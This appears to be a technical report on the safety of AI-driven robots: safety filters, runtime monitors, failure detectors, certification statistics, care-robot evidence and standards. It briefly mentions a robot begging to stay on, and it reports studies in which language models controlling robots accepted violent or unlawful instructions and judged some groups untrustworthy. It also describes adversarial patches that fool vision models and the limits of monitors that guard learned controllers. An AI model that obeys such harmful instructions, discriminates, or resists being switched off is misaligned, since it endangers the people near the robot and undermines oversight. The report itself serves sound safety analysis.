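Some dangers come from the instruction itself. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Hundt, Azeem and colleagues (2025) asked several language models to make decisions for a robot and varied the description of the person involved. The tasks included choosing a facial expression, deciding how closely to approach somebody, judging security risks and choosing whom to rescue. Models judged people described as "gypsy" or "mute" to be untrustworthy, but not people described as "European" or "able-bodied". When the researchers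 gave free-form instructions, models also accepted dangerous, violent or unlawful ones, including taking away a person's mobility aid.

The study tested models that newer ones have since replaced, and no robot carried out their written answers. It still identifies a kind of harm that limits on speed and force can't prevent. A robot that moves someone's crutches to another room may stay within every contact limit but leave that person unable to reach the toilet or escape a fire. A security robot that treats some visitors as suspicious may follow them or block their way while moving at a safe speed.

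Newer work gives little reason to think the problem has gone away. Researchers have induced AI-controlled robots to accept harmful instructions, including in tests that Barez reported in June 2026. *LEASH* (2026) introduces another benchmark for robots run by general AI models. It argues that these robots' safety has received much less attention than their abilities, and that earlier studies covered a limited range of situations.

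Neither ASIMOV-2.0 nor HomeSafe-Bench compares how a model treats different people in the same situation, so better scores on them are not evidence that models have become fairer. A robot maker could check for unequal treatment by running one scenario many times, changing only the person's description or appearance, and recording whether the robot keeps a different distance, calls for help less often or refuses more requests.

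## Can a safety layer keep a learned controller within limits?

A robot maker who can't count on an AI model to recognise every danger can put a separate check, called a safety layer, between the model and the motors. This layer can keep the robot within limits that a sensor can measure, such as a minimum distance from people, as long as the measurement is right and the robot still has a safe move available. The mathematics is well established, but there is less evidence that safety layers work with VLAs. That evidence comes from simulations and from real robot arms that worked among objects, not people.

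### The instructor's brakes

The Simplex architecture is a standard arrangement for machines whose main controller engineers can't verify. An advanced controller normally runs the machine, and a simpler backup takes over when a monitor detects that the machine is about to break a limit. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. The passengers are safe even if the learner drives badly, as long as the instructor always brakes in time.

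The backup has to keep the robot safe, but it doesn't have to be able to do the task. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this asymmetry as fundamental to Simplex. A home robot's backup might only slow the arm, stop it and hold it still. An engineer can check a program that small line by line, which nobody can do with a VLA of several billion parameters.

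The hard part is deciding when to switch to the backup. One method calculates the reachable set, which is every place the robot or the person could reach within a short time. Suppose the monitor calculates this for the next second. A person walking at 1.6 m/s could be anywhere within 1.6 metres of their current position, and a robot with a top speed of 0.5 m/s could be anywhere within 0.5 metres of its own. The two areas overlap once the gap is less than 2.1 metres, so the backup takes over at that distance. Calculating two seconds ahead doubles the distance to 4.2 metres, and in many homes the backup would then be in control most of the time.

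Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that in the traditional design, the backup controller keeps control permanently after a switch. A home robot that needed a restart after every false alarm would annoy its owner. Their version can return control to the neural network and retrain it after it has produced an unsafe command. They tested it on a wheeled rover in an obstacle field and on a controller for an artificial pancreas.

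Engineers can also avoid verifying the backup controller in advance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes systems that keep calculating a safe escape path while the machine runs, so that it can always switch to the latest one. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that checks made during operation can keep a system safe even if the main and backup controllers are both neural networks. In one of its case studies, the method prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft even though the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands. The proof requires a sound prediction of how everything nearby will move, which is harder to make for a young child than for an aircraft.

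### A barrier in one dimension

A safety filter can avoid an abrupt switch to a backup by changing the model's command only as much as necessary. The usual tool is a control barrier function, whose value h is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the limit.

Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from a person. If d is the distance between them, then

h = d − 0.5

The filter limits how quickly the robot may use up this margin:

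rate of change of h ≥ −a × h

The gain a is a number the designer chooses. If the person stands still and the robot approaches at speed v, the margin shrinks at v, so the rule becomes

v ≤ a (d − 0.5)

With a = 1 per second and d = 1.5 metres, the robot may approach at up to 1.0 m/s. At 1 metre it may move at up to 0.5 m/s, and at the 0.5-metre limit it has to stand still. If it always moves at the highest permitted speed, its margin above the limit after t seconds is the starting margin times e^(−at). The margin shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, so the robot never crosses the limit.

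If the person walks toward the robot at speed w, the margin shrinks at v + w, and the rule becomes

v ≤ a (d − 0.5) − w

At 1.5 metres from a person walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the robot's highest permitted speed is 1.0 − 1.6 = −0.6 m/s, so it has to back away at 0.6 m/s or faster. The filter therefore needs the person's speed as an input. If it used 1.6 m/s for everyone as a precaution, the robot would have to retreat from anyone within 2.1 metres, including someone asleep.

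In this example the filter just picks the lower of two speeds, the one the VLA commands and the one the rule permits. *Inverse Optimal Safety Filters* (2021) derives the same kind of formula for a one-dimensional system. A real arm moves in several directions at once, so the filter solves a small optimisation problem at every step. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives the general form:

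minimise ‖u − u_nom‖² subject to ∇h · (f + Bu) ≥ −αh

Here u_nom is the command from the main controller, u is the command the robot will carry out, and α is the gain. The term f describes what happens without a command, such as the person's walking, and B describes how commands move the robot. If u_nom already meets the condition, the filter does not change it.

Sometimes no command meets the condition. Suppose the robot can back away at no more than 0.5 m/s and the walking person is 1.6 metres away. Even at the robot's fastest retreat, the gap closes at 1.1 m/s and falls below the 0.5-metre limit after one second. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives tests for simple linear systems that a designer can run in advance to find where the filter will always have a command that is both safe and within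 the machine's physical limits.

A higher gain also requires harder braking. A robot that follows the limit exactly must decelerate at a × v, so at 1 m/s a gain of 1 requires a deceleration of 1 m/s². A gain of 10 would let the robot continue at 1 m/s until it was 0.6 metres from the person, but it would then have to brake at 10 m/s², which would probably topple a walking humanoid.

### Half a metre of error

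The guarantee applies to the distance the filter receives, which may differ from the true distance. If the sensor overestimates the true distance d by 0.5 metres, the filter applies the limit v ≤ a (d + 0.5 − 0.5), which is v ≤ a × d. The permitted speed then reaches zero only when the robot touches the person.

| True distance | Permitted speed, person still | Permitted speed, person walking closer at 1.6 m/s | Permitted speed, person still, distance overestimated by 0.5 m |
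|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 m | 2.0 m/s | 0.4 m/s | 2.5 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 1.0 m/s | Retreat at 0.6 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.5 m/s | Retreat at 1.1 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 | Retreat at 1.6 m/s | 0.5 m/s |

The robot with the faulty measurement starts at 1.5 metres and crosses the limit after about 1.1 seconds. The filter's numbers look correct throughout because its measurement still puts the robot a metre away.

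An error of this size can occur even when the sensors work. If the filter uses a camera image that is a quarter of a second old, a person walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s is already 0.4 metres closer than the image shows, and a robot moving towards the person at 1.0 m/s has closed the gap by another 0.25 metres.

A designer who knows the largest possible measurement error can add it to the filter's minimum distance, just as the protective distance includes an allowance for measurement error. Raising the minimum to 1.0 metre keeps the robot at least 0.5 metres away even at the largest error, but it also limits the robot to 0.5 m/s when it accurately measures a distance of 1.5 metres. The guarantee in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) also depends on disturbances staying within known bounds. The paper presents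 a faster, learned approximation of its filter as well, but the formal guarantee applies only to the exact version. Neither approach helps if the vision software doesn't detect the person at all, because that error has no upper bound.

### A filter on a VLA

In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) attached a barrier function to an existing VLA without retraining it. In their system, AEGIS, a vision-language model receives the instruction and a picture of the scene and names the one object most likely to get in the way, such as a red milk carton. A second network finds that object in the image, and depth cameras map it as a cloud of points in space. The software encloses the points in the smallest possible ellipsoid, puts another around the gripper, and uses the gap between the two as h. The correction itself takes about 0.36 milliseconds, so the filter hardly slows the robot.

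The researchers tested it on a simulated arm controlled by the VLA π0.5. They adapted 16 tabletop tasks by placing everyday objects near the target or in the arm's path, and ran 1,600 trials. The table gives the results when the arm could move and rotate its gripper.

| Task group | Collision-free, VLA alone | Collision-free, with AEGIS | Task success, VLA alone | Task success, with AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
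| Spatial | 14.0% | 68.0% | 59.3% | 68.5% |
| Goal | 20.0% | 76.5% | 60.0% | 82.8% |
| Object | 18.0% | 71.3% | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Long | 16.5% | 59.8% | 54.3% | 46.3% |
| Average | 17.1% | 68.9% | 57.8% | 67.5% |

The safety filter didn't reduce task success on average. Without it, the arm often knocked over an obstacle, which then hid the object it was meant to pick up. On the long tasks, however, the filter lowered success by eight percentage points. Hu and colleagues observed that a detour can take the arm into positions that were rare in the VLA's training, such as unusually high above the table, where the VLA may behave erratically and never get back to the task. A robot near people could have the same problem after every avoidance manoeuvre.

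The arm still hit something in 31.1% of trials, despite a mathematical proof that the gripper would not collide. The proof assumes that the system picks the right obstacle and encloses it completely. Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions mainly to failures of those assumptions. The vision-language model named the wrong object, the software got the obstacle's position wrong, or a clean-up step that discards the farthest 20% of the points made the obstacle look too small. The filter also protected only the gripper, so the arm's elbow could still hit things.

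The researchers also ran AEGIS on a real arm, where it avoided obstacles that the unaided VLA hit, but they report no success rates for those trials. A robot in a family kitchen would also need to handle fast-moving obstacles and avoid collisions with any part of its body, which they leave to future work.

*Your Model Already Knows* (2026) proposes a similar layer, a filter guided by the VLA's own attention to parts of the image. It cites work by Brunke and colleagues that uses barrier functions to enforce semantic rules as well as to prevent collisions. A semantic rule could be to keep a full cup away from a laptop.

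### Detecting a failing task

A failure detector leaves the robot's commands unchanged but raises an alarm when a task seems to be going wrong, so that the robot can stop or ask for help. *SAFE* (2025) describes one that uses the numbers inside the VLA's network, which often fall into a different region when the VLA fails than when it succeeds, even across different tasks. A small additional network turns these numbers into a failure score in under a millisecond.

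The usual measure of a failure detector is the chance that it scores a random failed run higher than a random successful one, where guessing gives 50%. In simulation, the better of two versions scored 78% on tasks it had not been trained on. On a real arm, with 13 tasks such as closing a drawer and putting a knife on a plate, it scored 87% on familiar tasks but only 64% on new ones. This drop is a serious weakness for a home robot, because VLAs fail most often on unfamiliar tasks.

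A detector can interrupt a robot that is working properly. The researchers set the alarm threshold so that at most a chosen share of successful runs, for example 15%, should trigger an alarm. For a robot that did ten tasks a day successfully, that would allow one or two needless interruptions a day. The limit holds only if new tasks resemble those used to set the threshold, and in three of the five test settings the detector raised more false alarms than the limit allowed.

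SAFE also detects failed tasks, not danger to people. A robot that puts the knife on the plate has succeeded at its task, even if the blade passed a centimetre from someone's fingers. In one of the real-arm examples, the alarm came after the object had slipped out of the gripper. An alarm at that point can stop the robot from carrying on with an empty gripper, but it is too late to prevent the drop, which could injure someone if the object were a pan of hot oil.

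### Training the limits into the model

Developers can also train the VLA itself to avoid unsafe actions. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, first define safety requirements, then provoke many kinds of unsafe behaviour and use reinforcement learning to suppress them. The training seeks the highest task score R while keeping the safety cost C below a limit b:

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ b

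According to Papernotes' *SafeVLA*, a third-party summary, the method cut the cost of safety violations by 83.58% and raised task performance by 3.85% on tasks in which a mobile robot handled objects. If those figures are right, training can make a VLA much safer without making it less useful, but about a sixth of the original cost remains.

The E in the formula stands for an average, so a robot can meet the limit and still have a serious accident. If b is 1, a robot that has 99 runs with no violation and one with a cost of 100 meets the limit exactly. A barrier function applies to every movement, so it would prevent the bad run if the measurements it uses were right.

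*ShieldVLA* (2026) attributes many of the remaining violations to this kind of training, which combines task success and safety in one score, so a gain in one can offset a loss in the other. Its own method estimates whether the robot can still avoid an unsafe state. Training rewards task progress while the robot can, but only recovery when it is close to danger. Compared with SafeVLA, this reduced the safety cost by an average of 57% over five benchmarks and raised the task success rate by 0.13. The safer behavior is still learned, and may not carry over to a room unlike any in the training.

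Training and filtering work well together. A VLA trained to rarely give dangerous commands needs fewer corrections from the filter. Hu and colleagues also suggest adding the unusual positions their filter puts the robot in to the VLA's training data, so that the VLA can finish the task after a detour.

### What a safety rating measures

Both 68.9% and 87% fall far short of the reliability that engineers expect of a protective device. The machine safety standard ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions from level a to level e by how often they fail dangerously. Level d, a common requirement for industrial robots, means an average of less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. The estimated rate for the emergency stop circuit in the Siemens humanoid cell is more than a hundred times lower. These rates count failures of the protection, such as a scanner that no longer detects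 people, not injuries.

Engineers calculate these rates by combining the failure rates of all the parts in the circuit. Manufacturers know from tests and experience how often a relay or a contactor sticks. Duplicate parts greatly lower the combined rate. If two contactors each fail to open once in 1,000 attempts, and they fail independently, both fail together once in a million attempts.

A neural network doesn't fit this method because its errors don't come from worn parts. It may work exactly as built and still classify a child under a blanket as a cushion every time it receives that image. Two copies of the network would make the same mistake, and two different networks trained on similar photographs might too, so engineers can't multiply their error rates as they do for contactors. The error rate also depends on the surroundings, so a detector that misses one person in 10,000 in a bright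 showroom may miss far more in a dim bedroom.

Engineers deal with errors in ordinary software by writing down what the program must do, tracing each requirement to the code that fulfils it, and reviewing and testing that code. Nobody can trace a requirement such as detecting a crouching child to a particular part of a neural network. *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a 2026 survey by Li, Yin and colleagues, lists certified robustness for a robot's movements as an open problem.

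### How many hours a proof takes

If engineers can't calculate a failure rate, they can try to measure it. Suppose a robot has a constant rate of λ dangerous failures an hour. The chance that it gets through n hours without one is e^(−λn). If it does get through, the 95% upper bound on its rate is the λ for which that chance is only 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = 2.996 / n ≈ 3 / n

Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million per hour takes three million hours without a failure. Running day and night, 100 robots would need about 3.4 years to log those hours. At eight hours a day, they would need more than ten years. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million hours.

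The Figure humanoid at BMW ran behind barriers for about 1,250 hours. Even if it had no dangerous failures, the trial could at best have shown a rate below one dangerous failure per 417 hours. That bound is 2,400 times the limit for performance level d.

Software updates make the task harder because hours collected before a change to the VLA are evidence about a different system. A maker that releases a new model every three months would need nearly 1,400 robots running around the clock to collect three million hours before each release. A fleet of 100,000 home robots working two hours a day would collect them in 15 days, but the maker would be testing the new model on its customers. Simulation can produce the hours more cheaply, though the resulting bound applies only to the simulated world.

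### Does only the layer need the proof?

Advocates of safety layers reply that nobody has to prove anything about the VLA. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes the view that engineers can certify a machine whose main controller they can't verify, provided they verify the backup, the monitor and the switching logic. If the VLA gives a dangerous command once an hour and the layer lets one in a million of those commands through, the robot does something dangerous once in a million hours on average.

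Testing the layer alone is also much quicker, because testers can stage dangerous moments instead of waiting for them. Suppose a home robot works 60 hours a month and meets one real danger in that time. To miss less than one danger per million hours, the layer can miss no more than about one in 16,700. By the same statistics, demonstrating this takes 50,000 staged dangers without a miss. At two minutes each, these tests would take about 1,700 hours, compared with three million hours of ordinary operation.

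A safety layer can keep a learned controller within limits if the layer depends only on simple measurements. Enforcing a speed limit requires a sensor on each joint, and an engineer can calculate how often those sensors fail. A laser scanner can measure the distance to the nearest object without identifying it, and some scanners are safety-rated. However, many scan only a flat plane near the floor, so they may detect a child's ankles but not a hand reaching across a table.

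A safety layer that has to recognise objects contains the kind of network it was meant to guard against. AEGIS reduced the number of trials with collisions by about five-eighths, and most of its misses came from the networks that find the obstacle, not from the barrier function. If the layer uses the same camera as the VLA, a smear on the lens can blind both at once. Li and colleagues describe printed patches that mislead a VLA through its camera, and the same patches might also mislead a layer with a similar vision network.

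The 50,000 staged dangers cover only the hazards on the list they come from. A filter that keeps the robot half a metre from people does nothing about a gas tap left open. Somebody has to think of each hazard and express it as a quantity the robot can measure. For boiling water, this could be the horizontal distance between the kettle's spout and the nearest hand. But the robot may have to help someone hold their cup, and a minimum distance would prevent that. An AI model could decide when to relax the limit, but the layer would then depend on the model's judgement again.

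The layer also needs a safe action to switch to, which a humanoid on a staircase may not have. Even on level ground, limits can conflict. If two people walk toward a robot from opposite ends of a corridor, backing away from one brings it closer to the other, and the filter can't find an action that satisfies both distance limits. The designer has to decide in advance which limit the robot may break, for instance by having it stand still and allowing light contact at a harmless speed. A planner can avoid some of these conflicts by keeping the robot out of a narrow corridor while anyone is in it.

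## What changes when the robot cares for, serves or guards people?

Factories protect workers from robots by training the workers, fencing off the machines and putting stop buttons within reach. Most of these protections are missing in a bedroom, a restaurant or a lobby. The person beside the robot may be three years old or ninety, have dementia, or be lying down or leaning on a walking frame. They can't always step back or reach a button. A robot that washes, dresses or lifts people also has to touch them, so it can't keep a safe distance.

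Little of the evidence on robots that care for, serve or guard people concerns AI agents. In the best-known experiment on trust, a hidden researcher steered the robot. Most care trials tested social robots that don't lift anyone, and 1X's home robot NEO depends partly on remote employees.

### Helping someone out of bed

Suppose a robot helps an 85-year-old woman move from her bed to a chair. She weighs 60 kg and can stand with support. The robot has to raise her upper body, swing her legs over the side of the bed, let her sit for a moment, help her stand and turn her toward the chair. Even before she moves, the robot could trap her arm, a catheter tube or an alarm cord hidden under the blanket as it slides its forearm under her back.

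A robot that lifts a 60 kg person applies large forces even when everything goes well. The person weighs about 590 newtons, so two arms sharing the load equally would each press with about 295 N. That is more than twice the 140 N that industrial guidance allows for a squeeze on the chest. Designers can't keep every contact weak, so they have to control how the force is distributed. Spread over 300 square centimetres of padding, 295 N is a pressure of about 1 N per square centimetre, but on a 10 square centimetre metal edge it is about 30 N per square centimetre. These figures leave out sliding, which can tear thin, aged skin.

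Her weight can also topple the robot. If a 90 kg humanoid supports half her weight 40 cm in front of its centre of mass, the combined centre of mass moves forward by 10 cm. On a foot 20 cm long, that is the distance from the middle to the toe. The robot would be about to tip onto her unless it leaned back or put a foot forward.

The right way to stop changes from one moment to the next:

| Stage | If the robot holds still | If it lets go | Usually better |
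|---|---|---|---|
| Arms under her, still lying | She can't move away | Little happens | Withdraw slowly |
| Upper body half raised | She may slide sideways | She drops back, perhaps against the bed rail | Lower her to the mattress |
| Sitting on the edge | She is safe while the arms stay in place | She may faint and fall forward | Keep supporting her and call someone |
| Half standing | Her knees tire and her weight shifts to her armpits | She falls | Sit her down, if the bed is still behind her |
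| Turning toward the chair | The same, with no seat below her | She falls | Finish the turn and sit her down |

Letting go is acceptable only at the start of the lift. Under the emergency stop standard, nobody should have to think through the effects of a stop before triggering it, but a relative stopping this robot would need to know which stage it had reached. The robot therefore has to work out how to end the movement safely, using software tested at every stage. Electric patient hoists commonly have an emergency lowering device that works without power, and a lifting robot would need an equivalent.

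The person a care robot is holding has the most reason to stop it, but she may find this hard if her hands are holding on to it or her voice is weak. If she has dementia, she may shout "stop" at every touch or push the robot away because she doesn't recognise it. If the software classified the push as a loss of balance, the robot would tighten its grip on her as she tried to get free.

If a person's knees give way while a robot is supporting her, her hips can drop 85 cm to the floor in about 0.4 seconds. A relative with a stop button would react far too late, and a vision-language-action (VLA) model working from a quarter-second-old image would have almost no time left to respond. The robot has to catch her using force sensors in its arms and a fast low-level controller.

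### Following a robot that has already failed

People may also trust a robot that has given them good reason not to. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes an experiment that Paul Robinette and colleagues ran with 42 volunteers, most of them college students. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each volunteer to a conference room. In some sessions, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. In others, it stopped moving and an experimenter said it had broken down.

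The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot lit up in red, with white arms for pointing. It directed them to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked doorway they had entered through. Robinette, Howard, Wagner and their colleagues report that all 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, although half had just seen it perform poorly.

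All 13 people followed the robot, which is striking, but a sample that small is compatible with a true rate as low as 79%. Following it was also a reasonable guess, since a building's guide robot might lead to a closer exit. In earlier simulation studies without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes, so the effect may depend on smoke, noise and time pressure.

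The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations the researchers considered for why participants followed the robot. They may have sensed that they were in no real danger, been polite, or thought they had to follow it to complete the experiment. If they were being polite, the study would be weaker evidence about how people behave in fires but not about care, because a polite patient might also let a robot continue a lift that feels wrong.

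Obvious mistakes during the emergency itself made people doubt the robot, but some still followed its directions toward a dark room blocked by furniture. So a manufacturer can't assume that a family that has seen a robot drop a cup will stop it from carrying a baby's bath.

### Human shape and authority

A human shape can encourage the same mistake, because two hands suggest that a robot can do whatever people do with theirs. NEO is five feet six inches (168 cm) tall and has hands, but its maker says it can't pick up very heavy, hot or sharp things. A dinner guest may not know this and pass it a hot pan. People also tend to assume that skills come together, as they normally do in an adult, but a robot's ability to fold shirts doesn't show that it will notice a toddler underfoot.

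The evacuation experiment can't show how much a human body adds to trust, because its robot looked little like a human apart from its pointing arms. A label may be enough to make people trust a robot. Robinette asked whether people would leave their babies with a machine that carried a sign calling it a "child-care robot".

The Georgia Tech researchers suspect that their robot became an authority figure. A security robot has that role from the start, so people may obey it even when it sends them the wrong way. It also approaches people who may run, push back or refuse to move, and it has to handle each reaction differently.

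If anyone can reach a guard robot's stop button, an intruder can disable the robot, but if only security staff can stop it, a bystander it has pinned against a wall can't get free. One solution is a button that anyone can reach but that stops only the robot's movement, leaving its cameras and alarm running. This protects the bystander, and an intruder who uses the button to get past the robot is still noticed.

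Serving robots raise simpler problems. A tray at an adult's waist height can put hot soup level with a child's face, and diners may reach across a moving robot to help themselves. Staff can reduce both risks by putting lids on hot dishes and having the robot stop before anyone takes a plate.

### An employee inside the home robot

1X relies on remote employees for chores that its home robot, NEO, can't do alone. According to DroneXL (2025), the company's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, said that "much of the work will be done by teleoperators in the beginning". In this arrangement, which 1X calls Expert Mode, the owner lists the harder tasks and schedules a time, and an employee in a virtual-reality headset then steers the robot (Road to VR, *In-home Helper Robot 'NEO' Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*).

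The employee sees the home through NEO's cameras. Owners use an app to set the hours when an operator may take control and to mark rooms, such as bedrooms and bathrooms, that the robot may not enter under remote control, according to Ynetnews' *NEO*. 1X also promises to blur the faces of people who don't want to appear on video. It uses the recordings to train its AI, and Børnich has said, "If we don't have your data, we can't improve the product". Owners can opt out of some collection and sharing, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*. These accounts describe 1X's promises around the October 2025 launch, not how the service has worked in customers' homes.

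An operator adds the human judgement to tell a sleeping cat from a cushion, understand why somebody is crying, or abandon a task that has become risky. But operators work over a network, see only what the cameras show and may react late. They are also present only at agreed times. If an owner allows two hours a day, no operator is watching for the other 22, so the operator can't be the robot's general safety supervisor.

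The ban on hot, heavy and sharp things removes many of the worst household hazards, but only if somebody recognises them. A kettle that boiled five minutes ago looks the same as a cold one, and an operator would not feel its heat, so the robot would need a temperature sensor to enforce the rule.

Privacy protections can conflict with safety. Blurring a face may hide pain or fear, and an operator who isn't allowed to steer the robot into a bathroom can't use it to help someone who has fallen there. Road to VR reports that 1X might be able to blur out whole people. If it does, the robot's own collision software still needs the unblurred image, because otherwise it may not detect a person it has to avoid.

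Slow work also gives the operator more time to see inside the home. DroneXL reports that NEO took two minutes to fold a sweater in early tests. At that rate, folding 15 garments would take half an hour. The owner agrees to this, but a child, a guest or a paid carer may not know that an employee is watching, and so wouldn't know to ask for face blurring.

Opinions of the Neo home robot differ sharply, though few people have tried it. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* reports an informal poll of the site's WhatsApp followers about a robot that learns from data recorded in users' homes. Of the 870 who answered, 340 called it awful and a breach of privacy, 409 were unsure but liked the idea of a housekeeping robot, and 48 were happy to allow the training. The respondents chose to take part, so the results don't represent the public.

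1X describes remote operation as a temporary step toward autonomy. A commentary in The Robot Report also describes it as a route to full autonomy, but urges the company to offer NEO as a platform for remote work, with people miles away controlling humanoids in homes, hotels and care facilities. The commentary acknowledges the risk to privacy. Such a service would keep a human in charge of unfamiliar situations, but someone the residents never see would regularly control a robot in their home.

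Switching between operator and AI can also lead people to trust the AI too much. An owner who has watched an employee steer NEO skilfully may credit the AI and let it try the same task alone the next day. The household needs a clear signal of whether a person or the AI is in control.

### What care trials have measured

*Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies* (Kim and Jeon, 2026), the largest recent synthesis of care-robot trials, covered 34 randomised trials with 2,476 participants and found little reliable benefit. The robots included PARO, a seal-shaped companion that responds to touch, and small humanoids such as Nao. The review only included robots with a social function, so its results don't transfer to machines that lift people.

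Kim and Jeon pooled results for seven outcomes, such as depression, agitation and quality of life. Only neuropsychiatric symptoms, such as anxiety or delusions in people with dementia, showed a statistically significant improvement, averaging 0.44 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.84). In a new care setting, the effect could plausibly range from a worsening of 0.42 to an improvement of 1.30. The result was no longer statistically significant in five of the six checks that left out one study at a time.

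The trials are a weak basis for firm conclusions. None had a low risk of bias, partly because participants and staff know whether a robot is in the room. The median trial analysed 62 people, and only two of the 34 trials took place in the community or at home. Kim and Jeon conclude that the evidence doesn't support routine use and that robots should assist human carers, not replace them. They consider PARO sessions of 20 to 30 minutes, two or three times a week with trained staff, among the more promising uses. Such sessions are very different from a home robot keeping someone company all day without staff.

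The seven outcomes did not include injury or emotional dependence, and most trials stopped measuring within 16 weeks. The trials therefore can't show what happens when a lonely person has lived with a robot for three years and the manufacturer changes its personality or ends the service. Dependence can also be physically dangerous, because somebody who relies on a robot for company may hide its faults from relatives or hesitate to switch it off, as the volunteers did when their robot begged to stay on.

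Robots that move patients' bodies are closer to the bed example, but researchers have rarely reported their safety clearly. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied robots in rehabilitation-oriented interventions for older adults*, found 11 studies, five of them on physical rehabilitation with devices such as a robotic glove and a leg exoskeleton. Several studies either didn't report harmful events or didn't separate those the robot caused from ordinary medical complications. Xu and colleagues warn that missing reports don't mean nothing happened, and they ask researchers to record falls, pain, skin problems, near misses and device stoppages separately in future studies.

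Even with perfect reporting, the five physical studies would have been too small to give a precise injury rate. They had 525 participants in total, including comparison groups. If all 525 had used a robot and none had been injured, the true injury rate could still have been one in 175.

*Nonverbal AI-Based Communication Robot for Staff in Disaster-Affected Care Facilities* (July 2026) did compare ratings of collisions, falls and feeling unsafe between two periods with the robot. The ratings did not differ significantly, and nobody reported an adverse event caused by the robot. This is mildly reassuring about a communication robot. But comparing two periods with the robot can't show whether the unit was safer without it, and the robot's job didn't include lifting anyone.

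Evidence is also sparse for frail people, who may benefit most from physical help and be hurt most by a fall. *Effectiveness and usability of care robots in supporting older adults*, a 2025 review, searched more than 25 years of publications and found only nine studies of people living with frailty. *Utilisation of robots in nursing practice*, a summary of earlier reviews, found too little evidence from nurses who work with robots. It also found a belief that robots can help, along with concerns about liability and patient safety.

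### Should a standard set limits for behaviour?

The international standard for personal care robots, ISO 13482, dates from 2014, and ISO is revising it. ISO (2014) does not cover industrial robots, flying robots, toys or medical devices. Manufacturers have to assess the risks of each model, mark the controls clearly and give safety warnings. BSI, the British standards body, lists falls, collisions, navigation errors and wrong autonomous decisions among the risks.

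Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, argues in IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) that keeping a robot within its safety limits is not enough. He thinks safety depends on how the person and the robot affect each other. The robot's movement changes what the person does, which changes what the robot senses and does next. For example, a robot might approach an older man slowly and stop half a metre away, as its safety filter requires. If he steps back in surprise and trips over a rug, he can break a hip even though the robot never touched him or exceeded a limit.

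Lee accepts that ISO 13482 and its guidance recognise hazards such as unpredictable movement, but objects that the revision sets no binding criteria or test methods for dangers that arise when people and robots interact. He says manufacturers can't avoid the problem by restricting where the robot works, because children, visitors, pets and clutter are normal in a home.

Lee also asks whose behaviour counts as normal. A person walking at 1.6 m/s clears a one-metre doorway in about 0.6 seconds, while someone with a walking frame moving at 0.4 m/s needs 2.5 seconds. A robot timed for the faster person may start forward while the slower one is still in its way. Lee wants older people represented in the groups that write assumptions about normal behaviour into standards.

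*The Deployment and Use of Social Robots for Home-Based Healthcare* (Karaosman, 2026) found that designers include too few of the people these robots affect. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrated on physical safety, with less work on social and ethical questions.

There is still a good case for leaving these dangers to risk assessment. A small companion robot and a 90 kg humanoid can surprise people in different ways, and there is no agreed measure of how startling a movement is. A numerical limit set too early could give false confidence. For example, ISO carried the industrial force limits into its 2025 standard even though volunteers had felt pain at much lower forces. Risk assessment lets a manufacturer consider the actual users, and it can require a lower speed in a care home than in an office.

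The weakness of this approach is that the manufacturer largely judges its own product. Two companies could assess similar robots, reach different conclusions and both claim to follow the standard. A family would then have no common result for comparing the robots. Lee's argument for test methods is therefore stronger than his argument for fixed limits. His complaint about enforcement is harder to make against ISO, because a standard becomes compulsory only through a law or a contract.

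ISO could specify a test without setting a pass mark. Researchers could have a robot approach people of different ages, some with walking frames, at set speeds and from set directions, with each person wearing a harness to prevent falls. They would record how often people stepped back, stumbled or reached for the robot, and manufacturers would publish the results. Sixty encounters without a stumble would still be compatible with a true stumble rate of 5%, and showing a rate below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 encounters without a stumble. The test could reveal bad design in how a robot approaches people, but the manufacturer would still have to analyse the rare accidents it missed.

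## What do standards and laws require, and who is liable?

No published international standard specifically covers humanoids that walk around a home, but general machinery and product laws can still apply to them. A new law makes it easier for an injured visitor to get compensation if the product was sold in the European Union after 8 December 2026. Most of these rules come from experience with conventional machines, and only a few address AI. The liability case at the end of the section is invented.

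### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

Committees of manufacturers, engineers and safety bodies write safety standards. A company does not have to follow a standard unless a law or a contract requires it.

EU law usually sets the goal and leaves the details to a standard. For example, the law requires that a fault in the control system not create a hazard, and a standard specifies how reliable a stop circuit has to be. Once the European Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a manufacturer that follows the standard gains a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities assume the machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they find evidence otherwise. A manufacturer may use another method but has to show that it achieves the goal.

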